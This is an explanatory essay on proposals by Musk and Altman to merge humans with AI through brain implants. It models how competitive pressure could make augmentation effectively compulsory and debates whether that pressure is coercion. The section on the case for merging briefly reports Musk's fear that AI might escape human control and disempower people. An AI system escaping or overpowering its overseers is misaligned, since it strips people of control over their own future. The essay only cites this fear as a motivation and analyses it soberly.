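# Competitive pressure to augment and the fate of people who decline neural enhancement

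## The proposal to merge with AI and the assumption that people may decline

Some founders of AI and neurotechnology companies propose that people merge with AI by connecting their brains to AI systems so closely that the two think and act together. The best-known advocates are Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI and co-founded the brain-interface company Merge Labs. Both expect AI to become more capable than any human and see merging as a way for people to keep a place in the world that follows. Advocates usually describe merging as something each person could accept or refuse. But if the devices worked as advocates hope, people without them would have to compete for jobs and influence with people who had them, and firms and armies that didn't use them would have to compete with rivals that did.

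### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records or stimulates brain activity and exchanges signals with a computer, from inside or outside the skull. The simplest kind is a headset with electrodes that pick up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). It needs no surgery, but the signal is blurred. Implants get a cleaner signal because their electrodes sit beside the neurons and can register single cells firing. Inverse's *Neuralink*, on the company's July 2019 public presentation, describes a chip with 1,024 electrodes on threads five microns thick, which a robot stitches into the brain. According to Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, software then interprets the brain activity that goes with an intended movement and turns it into a computer command.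 This lets a paralysed person move a cursor by thinking about moving it.

That is restoration, in which the device gives back an ability that illness or injury took away. Augmentation gives a healthy person an ability beyond the normal human range. It is one form of neural enhancement, which covers any drug, stimulation or implant meant to raise a healthy person's mental abilities. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Seth, 2024) separates medical from enhancing uses in much the same way, though the distinction depends on the purpose, not the device. In November 2026 the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a report on governing augmentative BCIs. The report arranges uses on a scale from treatment through restoration, assistance and optimisation to augmentation, according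 to Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026), and one headset can sit at several points on it depending on who wears it and why. A company can therefore develop an augmenting device while treating patients.

A man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, has used an implant from the University of California, Davis, to speak with 99% accuracy. Constantin (2026) reported in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that he used it daily for two years without researchers present and worked full time. Neuralink has implanted its device in more than 30 people, and the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed the company to start a pivotal trial in ALS, a late-stage trial whose results can support an application to sell a device. The implant remains experimental, and Silverman notes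 that even a successful trial would not automatically put it on the market.

A report by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations found no BCI on sale that had shown robust augmentation beyond normal human ability in real-world conditions. Firms do sell "focus" headbands for office use, and makers of consumer neurotechnology now outnumber makers of medical devices, but the sale of these products is not evidence that they improve cognition. The experts interviewed for the report expect the first real gains in the control of external devices, and after that in decoding speech without surgery. Cognitive enhancement of the kind needed to merge with AI would first require a deeper understanding of neuroscience. Nexithon Technologies notes that the report gives no dates for any of these advances.

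### What advocates mean by merger

Vance, in *The Merge*, a magazine profile of Neuralink's first patient, writes that Silicon Valley uses "the merge" to mean the moment when human and artificial intelligence "become one". Altman has used the term far more loosely, writing in a 2017 blog post, also called "The Merge", that people could put electrodes in their brains, "or we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". In Altman's view, the merger began years ago, with phones that tell people what to do and feeds that shape how they feel. The WinePress' *OpenAI's Sam Altman Predicts Man And Machine Will 'Merge'* (2025) reprints the post in full.

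Under such a loose definition, nearly everybody with a smartphone would be partly merged, and there would be little left to decline. A narrower definition is more useful, in which a merger is a union of a human brain with AI close enough for the two to act as one agent. Nothing built so far comes near that. Vance writes of the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, as having AI fused into his brain, but the implant let him move a cursor, play chess and send messages. Губайловский reports in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли* that Neuralink has since shown a trial participant who had lost the ability to speak using thought alone to call up Grok, the AI agent from another of Musk's companies, and give it a task. This is a large gain for the participant, but it is still a person giving instructions to a separate program, with thought in place of a keyboard.

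A fuller union would also require the computer to send information into the brain. Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 explainer based on interviews with Musk and others, describes how far this might go. At one level, a person who wanted a fact would simply know it, and could not tell whether it came from memory or the internet. At the next, a person could download *Moby Dick* and discuss its themes as if they had read it. The technologist Ramez Naam, one of the people interviewed, thought both were possible in principle but expected the second to take a very long time, if it ever came.

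### Musk's and Altman's case for merging

Musk told Wait But Why that AI is "obviously going to surpass human intelligence by a lot", after which either a small group might monopolise its power or the AI itself might escape control. He had chosen brain interfaces over genetic enhancement because a child takes twenty years to grow up and "we just don't have that amount of time". Axios' *Elon Musk* reports his conclusion that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI.

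At Neuralink's 2019 presentation, Musk described merging with AI as optional. He said the company's long-term aim was "symbiosis with artificial intelligence", but added, "This is not a mandatory thing!" It was "a thing that you can choose to have if you want". He argued that people would want it because "even in a benign A.I. scenario we will be left behind". The Rooster's report on the event also quotes him as saying that with a fast enough interface, people could "go along for the ride" and would have "the option of merging with AI". Inverse reported his joke about the price, that a buyer could "repay the loan with superhuman intelligence".

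Musk ruled out a mandate but did not describe the prospects of people who turned the implant down. The remark about being left behind suggests an answer, as does the joke about the loan. Someone who used superhuman intelligence to repay the loan would do so out of higher earnings, and some of those earnings would presumably come from work that other people would otherwise have won.

Altman reaches the same conclusion out of a fear of conflict. He argued in the 2017 post that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". He said humans and machines should form one team whose members care about each other's well-being. In the alternative he described, humanity would serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer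 and then hands over to a larger one. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), a critical commentary on these passages, observes that writers who want to go beyond human limits tend to present the step as both a contest and fate. The description fits Altman, who thought the process "probably cannot be stopped" and called for worldwide coordination to prepare for it. He does not promise in the post that individuals may opt out.

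Merge Labs again describes merging with AI as a choice. The company launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others. Altman is a co-founder in a personal capacity, according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), which promises a natural way "for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI". Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* describes a plan to replace electrodes with ultrasound, which can reach centimetres into the brain, compared with a few millimetres for present implants. Proteins fused with the neurons would strengthen the signal, but delivering them would probably require a gene therapy that does not yet exist. The company plans to offer the technology to patients first, then to as many people as possible. Co-founder Sumner Norman, a neuroscientist, told Core Memory that the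 technologies restoring function today are the ones that "eventually create new functions if people want them".

### The four premises

Musk and Altman argue differently, and neither has laid the case out formally. Put together, it needs four premises.

1. AI will surpass unaided humans.
2. Whoever falls far behind in capability loses control of their own future.
3. Merged humans would keep pace with AI.
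4. People will merge freely, and those who do not want to may decline.

The first premise has the most support among people who build AI. The Nation (2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all expect AI to outperform humans generally within about five years. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but the forecast is now common in the industry.

The second premise predicts disempowerment, a lasting loss of the ability to influence one's own prospects and the decisions of one's society. The usual argument for this premise is an analogy with animals. Wait But Why notes that humans are not especially hostile to other species, yet do them immense damage while pursuing their own ends, because intelligence has given humans so much power over them. In this analogy, the stronger party need not wish anyone harm. Altman's version also requires that the two sides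 want something only one of them can have.

The third premise is the weakest as things stand. A human brain would probably slow a merged system down, and the timing is also bad. In 2017 Musk expected people without disabilities to be using the technology in eight to ten years. Most of that period has gone, and Neuralink is only now entering its pivotal trial with patients. Naam guessed at the time that healthy people might not start getting implants for 50 years. Alex Blania, another founder of Merge Labs, says the company's approach "will probably take many years". If the AI forecasts are even roughly right, AI will surpass unaided humans well before there is anything for healthy people to merge with. Advocates who find the goal urgent conclude that the work should speed up. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* calls for an "accelerated fusion of man and machine", on the grounds that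 it is otherwise hard to see how humans will keep their collective grasp on the world.

### What the argument implies for people who decline

If the devices do arrive in time and work, society will contain augmented people, who have taken up neural enhancement, and unaugmented people, who have not. Some of the unaugmented will lack access to the enhancement. Others, the people who decline, will have access but refuse it. The fourth premise is supposed to protect the position of those who decline.

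The problem comes from the second premise, which as stated applies to any two parties, including two groups of humans. Let *a* be the capability of AI, *m* that of merged people and *u* that of unaugmented people, and let *d* be the gap beyond which the weaker side loses control. (Capability is not a single number, but the argument already treats it as one.) The first two premises imply a problem for everybody once *a* − *u* is larger than *d*. Merging is meant to help by keeping *a* − *m* at or below *d*. But the lead of merged people over unaugmented people, *m* − *u*, equals (*a* − *u*) − (*a* − *m*). Once AI is more than 2*d* ahead of unaugmented people, merged people can stay within *d* of AI only by being more than *d* ahead of everyone who declined.

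If AI's lead over unenhanced people is between *d* and 2*d*, merged people could be close enough to AI to hold their own and close enough to other people not to dominate them. People who declined would still be too far behind AI, and would depend on merged people to keep it in check for them. This middle position disappears as AI improves, which advocates expect it to keep doing.

The four premises are still consistent with each other. People may be free to decline, in the sense that no law or surgeon compels them to accept, and still lose control of their future. But then, by declining, they lose the very thing that is supposed to make brain surgery worthwhile. Altman, at least, has allowed that some humans might overtake the rest. His 2017 post opens with the guess that humans will either merge or be surpassed, and it names two things that might surpass them, AI and "a genetically enhanced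 species", which would be descended from people.

The obvious reply is to restrict the second premise so that it holds between AI and humans but not among humans. This is somewhat plausible, because people already differ greatly in ability and wealth, and in many countries the less able keep their votes, property and legal protection. Augmented people would also have unaugmented parents and friends, while no AI system has such ties. If Altman is right that the danger lies in a fight for dominance, that fight may not arise between groups who share a country and its laws.

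Musk's version of the argument is harder to restrict to AI. He said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, so on his account the stronger party's goodwill is not enough, and it is unclear why augmented humans' goodwill would be. He has also worried about unequal power among humans. He told Wait But Why, in discussing who should hold advanced AI, that "if everyone's from planet Krypton, that's great", and that the danger lay in there being only one Superman. If affection and good intentions cannot protect people who decline augmentation, law and political institutions would have to, even as augmented people gained a growing share of influence over them.

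## How competition can make an optional enhancement necessary

How much a person loses by declining an enhancement depends on how many other people accept it. Someone who turns down a brain implant that nobody else has loses only the implant's direct benefits. Once their rivals for a job have it, they also become less likely to get the job, even though no employer or government requires it. Musk's assurance that nobody would have to merge could then remain legally true even if refusing put most people at too great a disadvantage. Economists have studied this kind of pressure since the 1970s, mostly in education, work and sport.

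### Positional and absolute benefits

A better memory makes it easier to learn a language or follow a long novel, even if everyone else's memory improves too. This is an absolute benefit. A better memory might also earn someone one of the hundred places at a medical school. This is a positional benefit, which comes from being ahead of others. It disappears if everyone makes the same improvement, because the school still has only a hundred places. Most enhancements would probably bring some of each.

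The word "positional" comes from the economist Fred Hirsch, who tried to explain in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) why people remain attached to economic growth when its results so often disappoint them. Hirsch never clearly defined a positional good. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs the idea as a scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as an Old Master painting, a stretch of seashore or a leadership job. Growth produces more cars but hardly any more top jobs. As more people qualify for those jobs, employers screen harder. Candidates then have to spend more time and money on education to get the same jobs, which Hirsch called a lengthening of the obstacle course.

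The economist Robert Frank uses the term differently, for goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with other goods of the same kind. On his account, people compete because they care about the comparison. But Tyssedal points out that a fixed supply, as in Hirsch's definition, is enough to cause wasteful competition even among people who don't care about status. Someone might get an implant only because they want to be a surgeon and there are few training posts.

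*Social norms as positional arms control agreements* (Frank, 1998) defines a positional arms race as "an escalating pattern of mutually offsetting investments" by rivals whose rewards depend on relative performance. Frank's examples include anabolic steroids, cram courses for university entrance tests and cosmetic surgery.

In these cases the investment improves performance or looks. The rat race described in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (Akerlof, 1976) can arise without any such improvement. In Akerlof's model, employers cannot observe ability, so they infer it from how hard people are willing to work. To avoid being mistaken for less able workers, able workers push themselves harder than they would like. *The Rat Race Revisited* (Van Boxtel, 2023) applies the model to law, consulting and investment banking, where pay is high and hours are long. An implant might come to serve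 the same purpose as the long hours. If the most ambitious applicants were also the most willing to have surgery, employers could treat the implant as a sign of ambition, and people who declined would lose jobs to people with implants, even if the implants did very little.

### The doping game

Sport offers the simplest formal model. In 1987 Gunnar Breivik, a Norwegian philosopher of sport, described doping as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each athlete does better by doping whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither doped. Haugen put the idea into mathematical form in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (2004).

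Two equally good athletes compete for a prize worth *a*. Each can take a drug that guarantees victory over a clean opponent. An athlete who takes it has a probability *r* of being exposed and would then lose *c*, so the expected loss is *rc*. If both stay clean, each wins half the time and expects *a*/2. If both take the drug, each still wins half the time but expects *a*/2 − *rc*. If only one takes it, that athlete expects *a* − *rc* and the other gets nothing. Whatever the opponent does, doping raises an athlete's expected winnings by *a*/2 and brings an expected loss of *rc*, so both athletes dope whenever *a* is greater than 2*rc*. That condition is easy to meet at the top of a sport, where a few people earn enormous sums and the rest earn almost nothing.

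The dilemma arises even if the drug is legal and harmless. Haugen (2023), in *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport*, replaces the drug with training, gives training a cost *C*, and gets the same game. The same reasoning applies to better diets, trainers and running shoes. A perfectly safe and lawful neural enhancement could therefore also start a race to adopt it.

Haugen doubts that ordinary business works this way, because profits in a competitive market are low and *a* > 2*C* would mean a return of more than 100% on the investment. This is a fair point about firms, but workers compete for jobs, and a good job can be worth decades of higher salary. Haugen does expect similar dilemmas in music, literature and film, and among social media influencers, where rewards are as unequal as in sport.

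### A worked example

Haugen's game assumes that the drug always works. Suppose instead that two people of equal ability compete for a job worth 100 to each, and that if only one enhances, that person gets the job 80% of the time. Enhancing takes 15 off a person's payoff, to account for the money, the surgical risk and the recovery. The table gives each person's average payoff, with the first person's figure first.

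| | Second person declines | Second person enhances |
|---|---|---|
| First person declines | 50, 50 | 20, 65 |
| First person enhances | 65, 20 | 35, 35 |

Enhancing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It brings 65 instead of 50 if the rival declines, and 35 instead of 20 if the rival enhances. So both enhance, and each has spent 15 for the same even chances they had before. Neither can escape by giving up the enhancement alone, because they would drop from 35 to 20. *Enhancement and Equality* (Bognar, 2012) describes the same trap for parents who could buy a gene therapy to make their children tall. They pay for an advantage at first, but later pay the same price just to avoid a disadvantage.

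So far the enhancement has been purely positional. If it also gives everyone who has it an absolute benefit *g*, two enhanced rivals expect 35 + *g* each. That is less than the original 50 only if *g* is below 15, the price of the enhancement. The race is therefore wasteful exactly when the enhancement would not have been worth buying for its own sake.

A person who declines enhancement does not benefit from a large *g*. If *g* is 40, two people who both enhance end up with 75 each, and most observers would call the technology a success, but a person who declines while their rival enhances still gets 20.

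There are therefore two separate complaints about an enhancement race. One is collective waste, because everybody pays and nobody gets ahead. The other is the loss to people who decline, which may be just as large when everyone else is delighted with the result. The two problems need different remedies. Making the device cheaper reduces the waste but leaves the person who declines with 20, and it may increase the number of enhanced rivals they face. Bognar adds that the waste falls unevenly, because a poor family may badly need for something else a sum that a rich family barely notices.

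People who decline may still gain from what enhanced people produce. Let *s* be the spillover a person receives when their rival enhances, perhaps through cheaper goods or better medicine. The person who declines now gets 20 + *s*, and is back to 50 only when *s* reaches 30. An enhanced person with an enhanced rival also receives the spillover and expects 35 + *g* + *s*, so the spillover does not make declining any more attractive. But a spillover too small to compensate people who decline can still leave two enhanced rivals better off than if neither had enhanced. With no absolute benefit (*g* = 0) and a spillover of 20, two enhanced people get 55 each, while a person who declined gets 40.

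### More than two applicants

Most jobs have more than two applicants. Suppose there are ten, and each one's chance of being hired is proportional to ability, with enhanced people rated 4 and everyone else 1. (In a contest between two people, these ratings give the enhanced person the same 80% chance as before.) If all ten decline, each has a 10% chance. If nine enhance, their ratings add up to 36, and the one who declined has a 1 in 37 chance, or 2.7%. That is a loss of nearly three-quarters of the person's original chance, compared with three-fifths when there was only one rival.

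A bigger field also changes how many people enhance. If nine of ten applicants had enhanced, the last could raise their chance from 2.7% to 10% by doing the same. On a job worth 100, that is a gain of 7.3, but the enhancement costs 15. With these numbers, only two people enhance. Each has a 25% chance of getting the job, worth 10 after paying for the enhancement, which is the same as before anyone enhanced. The other eight have dropped from 10 to 6.25. A third person who enhanced would end up with about 6.1, slightly less than by declining, so most people decline because the enhancement isn't worth its price.

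Bognar reaches a similar result with a different model, the Hawk-Dove game, in which two players who both fight over something may lose more than it is worth. If it would be harmful enough for everyone to enhance, some people enhance and the rest give way, and Bognar expects existing wealth and power to decide who is in which group. Haugen, Nepusz and Petroczi (2013), in *The multi-player performance-enhancing drug game*, also find that the shape of the rewards matters when there are many competitors. If prizes fall by equal amounts from one place to the next, either everybody takes the drug or nobody does. Other prize structures, which would include a single job with nothing for the runners-up, lead to more complicated outcomes.

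But an implant would usually last for more than one job application. Suppose the same ten people compete for three such jobs over a career and pay for the enhancement once. The last person without it would gain about 22 by enhancing, which is more than the price of 15, so all ten enhance. After paying for it, each can expect 15 from the three competitions, compared with 30 if the technology didn't exist. Anyone who declined alone would expect about 8. A full race is therefore more likely where people compete repeatedly, as they do for promotions, contracts or clients.

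### Buchanan's reply: enhancement raises productivity

The philosopher Allen Buchanan objects to treating enhancement mainly as a contest over fixed rewards. Writing, schools and computers gave their first users an advantage, but they also made human work far more productive, and Buchanan expects many biological enhancements to do the same. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, lists how this could benefit unenhanced people: lower prices, faster scientific progress, and help with threats such as pandemics and climate change.

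Buchanan also appeals to network effects, in which a thing becomes more valuable as more people have it. Many people with enhanced intelligence could do work together that a few could not. The benefit to each person would then grow as others caught up, whereas a positional benefit would vanish.

Applied to the worked example, Buchanan's claim is that *g* and *s* are large. This is a strong answer to the complaint about waste, because the calculation counted only the two applicants, and others may gain from their rivalry. Haugen illustrates the general point with oil producers, who lose profits when they fail to agree to limit output, while consumers get cheap fuel. Employers, customers and patients might likewise benefit when workers enhance themselves, even if those workers would rather not have done so.

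Bognar accepts that such benefits are possible but argues that an enhancement's positional effects may still outweigh them. Nobody can tell which is larger before knowing what the technology does. The benefits may also arrive late, and by the time an enhancement reaches everyone, the better-off may have moved on to the next one.

The reply is even weaker for people who decline, because the spillover has to cover their entire competitive loss, which in the example is twice the price of the enhancement. Millions of enhanced scientists and engineers might well produce gains that large for an average person. But the gains would come mostly as better and cheaper goods and services, and someone who keeps losing jobs has less to spend on them. People who never learned to read have benefited from the medicine and manufactured goods of literate societies, but have still found most well-paid work closed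 to them.

Douglas also questions whether every competitive loss matters morally. In Douglas's example, a student, Jane, cannot afford the latest textbook and takes a cognitive enhancer that her classmates are not using. This makes her classmates less competitive, but only by reducing an advantage that was arguably unfair. So a fall from 50 to 20 does not by itself show that anyone has wronged the person who declined, and it would take a separate argument to show that the pressure to enhance amounts to coercion.

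### Sparrow's enhanced rat race

The example also assumes a single enhancement that people buy once. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the worst problem is that enhancements would become obsolete. He supposes that they improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so that a device looks clumsy after five years and hopelessly dated after ten. If people can't replace their old devices, each newly enhanced group overtakes the one before, in what Sparrow calls an enhanced rat race. The period when a person is at their best relative to others, now perhaps twenty or thirty years, might shrink to two or three years in their early twenties.

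Neural implants could be particularly hard to replace. Surgery may scar or remove tissue that the next device needs. The brain may also need to be young and adaptable to learn to use an implant. Sparrow draws a comparison with cochlear implants, which audiologists recommend fitting as early as possible in children born deaf. Many people may also be unable to afford the best available device more than once.

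Suppose that in the job competition, each new version of the implant again multiplies ability by four. A worker with the first version then has a 20% chance against a rival with the second, the same odds that an unenhanced person faced at the beginning. Anyone still unenhanced has a 1 in 17 chance, or about 6%, against the same rival. Workers who can upgrade may pay another 15 to catch up, until the third version comes out. Accepting one enhancement would therefore not end the pressure, since a person with an old implant who refuses a second operation becomes someone who declines enhancement.

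Sparrow argues that large absolute benefits would not prevent this, because a person who got an implant only to think more clearly would still have to compete with younger people who had better ones. An obsolete device might even be worse than none. Sparrow imagines someone who never learned to read because an implant gave them direct access to the internet. The implant then stops working after its manufacturer goes out of business. Obsolescence could also undo some of the network effects Buchanan describes, if people with different generations of device could not work together.

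Sparrow concludes that a person may rationally take an enhancement when it is available and still prefer a world in which nobody could. Asking people whether they would buy the device would therefore not show whether they want it to be available.

Sparrow acknowledges that the argument depends heavily on how fast devices improve and how hard they are to upgrade. If a new generation of devices came only every few decades, people would fall behind at about the rate they do now as they age. If they could replace a device as easily as a phone, they would have to keep paying for upgrades but would not be permanently disadvantaged. A brain interface connected to an AI system might be closer to the phone, because much of the added ability would come from software running elsewhere, which the company could improve without touching the implant. The speed of the connection would still depend on the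 implanted hardware. Rapid progress would also give people a reason to wait for the next version, which could slow the race to augment at first.

In *Yesterday's child*, Sparrow (2019) makes a similar case about gene editing, where upgrading is harder still. Replying in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, Danaher agrees that supporters of enhancement have neglected a serious problem, but notes that even Sparrow does not present it as a decisive case against enhancement.

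### When no race starts

A person gains from enhancing if the increase in their chance of winning times the stake, plus any absolute benefit, exceeds the cost. In the contest between two people, enhancing raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points and the stake is 100, so the expected gain is 30 and the cost is 15. A large enough change in any of these quantities prevents the race.

The effect may be too small to start a race. If someone who enhanced alone won only 60% of the time, the gain would be 10 and neither person would pay 15 for it. Existing enhancers may be this weak. Erler and Forlini (2020), in *Neuroenhancement*, report that scientists do not agree on whether current drugs and brain stimulation produce significant and consistent improvements in healthy people. The effects also tend to be smaller in people who already perform well, who are presumably the ones applying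 for the most competitive jobs. But people act on the effect they expect, so a race can start over a device that barely works if enough people believe in it. Erler and Forlini suggest that anecdotes and placebo effects may account for some of the enthusiasm for enhancement.

*The Economics of doping* (Berentsen, 2002) models a contest between two athletes of unequal ability and finds that the favourite is more likely than the underdog to take the drug. In some cases the favourite still wins less often than if neither athlete could dope.

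High risk has the same effect as a high price. If brain surgery carried a risk that people valued at more than 30, nobody in the two-person example would have it to get the job. That is probably true for most healthy people today. This protection would weaken as surgery became safer. It is also incomplete, because people differ in how much risk they will accept, so a few bold applicants could take jobs from cautious ones without setting off a general race.

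In a third case, rank matters little. Suppose the loser can easily get another job worth 60. The stake is then only 40, the gain from enhancing is 12, and both people decline. Workers who are paid for what they produce, and who can find as much work as they want, lose little if a colleague is faster. The pressure should be strongest where a few winners take most of the rewards and losers end up much worse off.

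Finally, the competitors may make an enforceable agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that ice hockey players left to themselves skated without helmets, but usually voted in secret ballots for a rule that made everyone wear one (Taipei Times, 2005). The two job applicants are in the same position. Both prefer 50 to 35, so both would promise not to enhance, but each could then gain 15 by breaking the promise. The agreement holds only if the expected penalty is more than 15. If inspectors catch half of those who cheat, the penalty has to exceed 30. Weak enforcement may be worse than none, since Haugen finds that anti-doping work with little effect can leave everyone worse off.

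Social norms can sometimes restrain competition as penalties would. Frank gives the example of students who ostracise "nerds" and so discourage one another from studying ever harder. Eber (2008), in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered*, adds a preference for fair play to Haugen's model and finds that it can turn the game into a stag hunt, where each athlete is content to abstain from doping as long as the other does. An agreement then depends more on trust than on punishment. Doping is still the safer choice for an athlete who is unsure what the opponent will do, so it is important to have a credible way to coordinate.

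Implants should be easier to control than pills because, as Sparrow points out, surgeons must fit and maintain them, and governments already license surgeons. A national ban could therefore stop workers in one country from competing to get implants, though it would not bind foreign firms or rival states. It would also stop people from merging with AI, so advocates who believe that merging is humanity's best protection could not accept it, even though it is the remedy that would most directly protect people who decline implants.

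## Whether competitive pressure counts as coercion

Competition can leave a person who declines an implant much worse off, even though nobody has ordered or threatened them. Some writers call this coercion. The label matters because, as Kiener points out in *Coercion*, coercion normally makes consent invalid. If pressure from rivals does the same, a worker who has brain surgery to keep up has not validly agreed to it, and Musk's promise that merging is optional would mean very little. If the pressure is only ordinary competition, the worker has made a hard but familiar kind of choice.

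### Compulsion, direct coercion and indirect coercion

*Neuroenhancement, Coercion, and Neo-Luddism* (Erler 2020) distinguishes three cases by how the pressure arises. Compulsion makes refusal impossible, as when a government secretly puts a drug in the water supply. In direct coercion, an authority requires or expects enhancement and penalises refusal. The demand can be stated in a job advertisement or only hinted at by a manager. In indirect coercion, nobody requires enhancement, but if an employer hires the most productive applicants, however they became productive, and a drug raises productivity, applicants feel pressure to take it.

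Not everyone faces this pressure. Some people are talented enough to stay ahead without enhancement. Others cannot afford it and are left at a disadvantage, but Erler argues that they are not, strictly speaking, coerced, because a person can only be coerced into something they are able to do.

Erler also distinguishes coercion by how bad the alternatives are. Coercion is conditional if the person still has at least one acceptable alternative, such as a good career in a field where nobody expects enhancement. It is unconditional if the alternatives are so bad that nobody could reasonably expect the person to choose them. A law that punished refusal with prison would be unconditional coercion, even though a person could still choose prison. Indirect coercion can be either kind, since people without implants could be shut out of every decent career even if no employer ever mentioned implants.

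Many cases fall in between. If enhanced students raised the standard for a university degree beyond the reach of nearly everyone else, some people would say that a degree is a necessity, and others would point to careers that don't need one. Erler doesn't leave it entirely to the people affected to judge whether their options are good enough, because someone who would only accept a career as a supermodel has expensive tastes, and someone used to mistreatment may not notice how poor their options are.

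Conditional coercion can turn into unconditional coercion as alternatives disappear. Erler mentions this only in a footnote, but it is likely in an enhancement race. A lawyer who declines an implant might first move to a less competitive firm, then to a different profession. Others who declined would compete for the same shrinking set of jobs. It could be hard to say when the lawyer lost the last acceptable alternative.

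### Erler's comparison with computers and phones

Erler's defence of indirect pressure begins with neo-Luddites, people who reject most modern technology for ethical, religious or personal reasons. Their choice already puts them at a serious disadvantage, since many jobs require email and some employers take only online applications. Erler imagines one who wants an academic career but will write only by hand or on a typewriter. Making special arrangements for this applicant would be kind, but a university would not wrong the applicant by refusing. Few people think the law should protect neo-Luddites from such disadvantages.

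Erler then argues that this attitude is more than prejudice. Computers have made organisations more efficient, sped up medical research and made flying safer, and Erler thinks these benefits outweigh what is bad about pressing people to use them. Effective enhancers would bring similar benefits, because tired doctors would make fewer mistakes and scientists would find treatments sooner. Anyone who accepts the pressure to use computers should therefore accept indirect pressure to enhance, unless they can point to a further difference. Erler applies this conclusion even to unconditional coercion.

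Erler defends only some kinds of pressure. The right to bodily integrity, the right to resist unwanted interference with one's body, rules out compulsion and most direct coercion. There may be exceptions where lives are at stake. Some American hospitals, for example, have dismissed staff who refused flu vaccination. But on Erler's view, this right doesn't stop an employer from preferring a more productive applicant who chose to enhance.

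The argument relies heavily on what people now think about phones and computers, and most of them formed that opinion after the devices had spread. They may have judged the pressure acceptable or just got used to it. Erler also weighs the benefits for society as a whole, and the total benefit can be large even if people who decline lose a lot, as in the earlier job example.

Erler would consider compensating people for whom an enhancement was medically dangerous, much as states pay disability benefits, but not people who abstain out of preference or anti-technology beliefs. Erler argues that no persuasive arguments support a blanket rejection of enhancement, so being unable to live by such beliefs is a lesser loss than, say, losing one's self-respect. This is harsh on most people who decline. Liberal states usually protect religious and philosophical convictions without judging the arguments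 for them.

### Three exceptions

Erler accepts that indirect pressure becomes objectionable when the enhancer is unsafe. Amphetamines can cause addiction and psychosis, so it would be wrong to press doctors into taking them even if patients benefited. If students really needed such drugs to keep up, a ban might be justified. But Erler warns against holding enhancers to a stricter standard than other technology, noting that people accept some uncertainty about the long-term effects of mobile phones.

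An enhancer may also help people adapt to conditions they should not have to endure. Erler imagines a pill that cuts the need for sleep to four hours and dulls interest in friends and family. A few workers take it, work 120 hours a week and win promotions, until working 100 hours or more a week becomes normal for everyone. In this case, Erler would protect workers with a legal limit on working hours. In another example, a company cancels bereavement leave because a drug can now suppress grief.

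The last exception covers side effects other than harm to health. Waiters who took a memory enhancer to keep track of orders might be tormented by memories they would otherwise have forgotten. Office workers might stay so focused after work that they could not relax with their families. Erler's objection would no longer apply if the effects could be limited to working hours.

All these exceptions concern harm to the person who takes the enhancer. So on Erler's account, someone who declines a safe enhancer with no bad side effects has no grounds to complain about the pressure, however much they lose by declining.

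### The comparison applied to a brain implant

People can leave a phone at home or replace it with another brand. An implant differs most obviously in that it requires opening the skull, which risks bleeding and infection. Erler's safety exception covers these risks, and any pressure on healthy people to get present-day implants would probably be wrong under it. But this difference may not last, because Merge Labs hopes to replace electrodes with ultrasound, and surgery may become much safer.

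Removing an implant is a harder problem. A surgeon may be able to take it out, but scarring could remain, and a brain that has adapted to it might not return to how it was. A few bad years in the job market could therefore push someone into a decision they could never fully reverse. Pasquale (2010), in *Cognition-Enhancing Drugs*, raises a similar problem about drugs. If a person freely starts taking a drug that creates a need to keep taking it, it is unclear whether the later use is still autonomous.

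A person with an implant would also depend on its manufacturer for repairs and software. If the company doubled its subscription price and the user could neither switch to a rival nor safely go without, the company would have a power over that user that no phone maker has over its customers. Someone who gave in to indirect pressure from competitors could then face direct pressure from a supplier.

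Finally, an implant records brain activity, some of which a person may never have meant to express. Erler discusses a related danger, "brainjacking", in which hackers take over an implant and perhaps read or alter memories. Erler thinks a non-trivial risk of brainjacking would be a solid reason to prevent even indirect coercion, and suggests that keeping implants offline might remove the risk. But an implant that merges a person with AI can't stay offline if the AI runs on computers outside the skull. The manufacturer would also have access to the data without hacking anything.

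So the comparison with phones suits a removable headset much better than an implant. Erler could accept all of this, since most of it falls under the exceptions. But if companies made devices that were safe, reversible, interchangeable and private, Erler's argument would apply to them in full.

### The "new normal"

Debates about enhancement usually set the freedom of users against equality, and Pasquale adds the freedom of people who would rather refuse. Pasquale argues that technologies that begin as optional slowly become mandatory in daily life, and that the "free choice" to take a drug can become "a de facto requirement of market competition". Erler treats the spread of computers as evidence that people can live with such pressure, but Pasquale sees a similar history as a reason to ask where enhancement is heading before celebrating it.

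Pasquale is especially worried about drugs that alter mood, because people learn about their situation from their emotions. Someone who takes a pill to stay cheerful in a bad job has, in Pasquale's terms, a faulty source of data. If employers rewarded cheerfulness, the workers best placed to see that something was wrong would be at a disadvantage. Erler would object to many of these cases too, but the two disagree more clearly about a device that only made people think faster.

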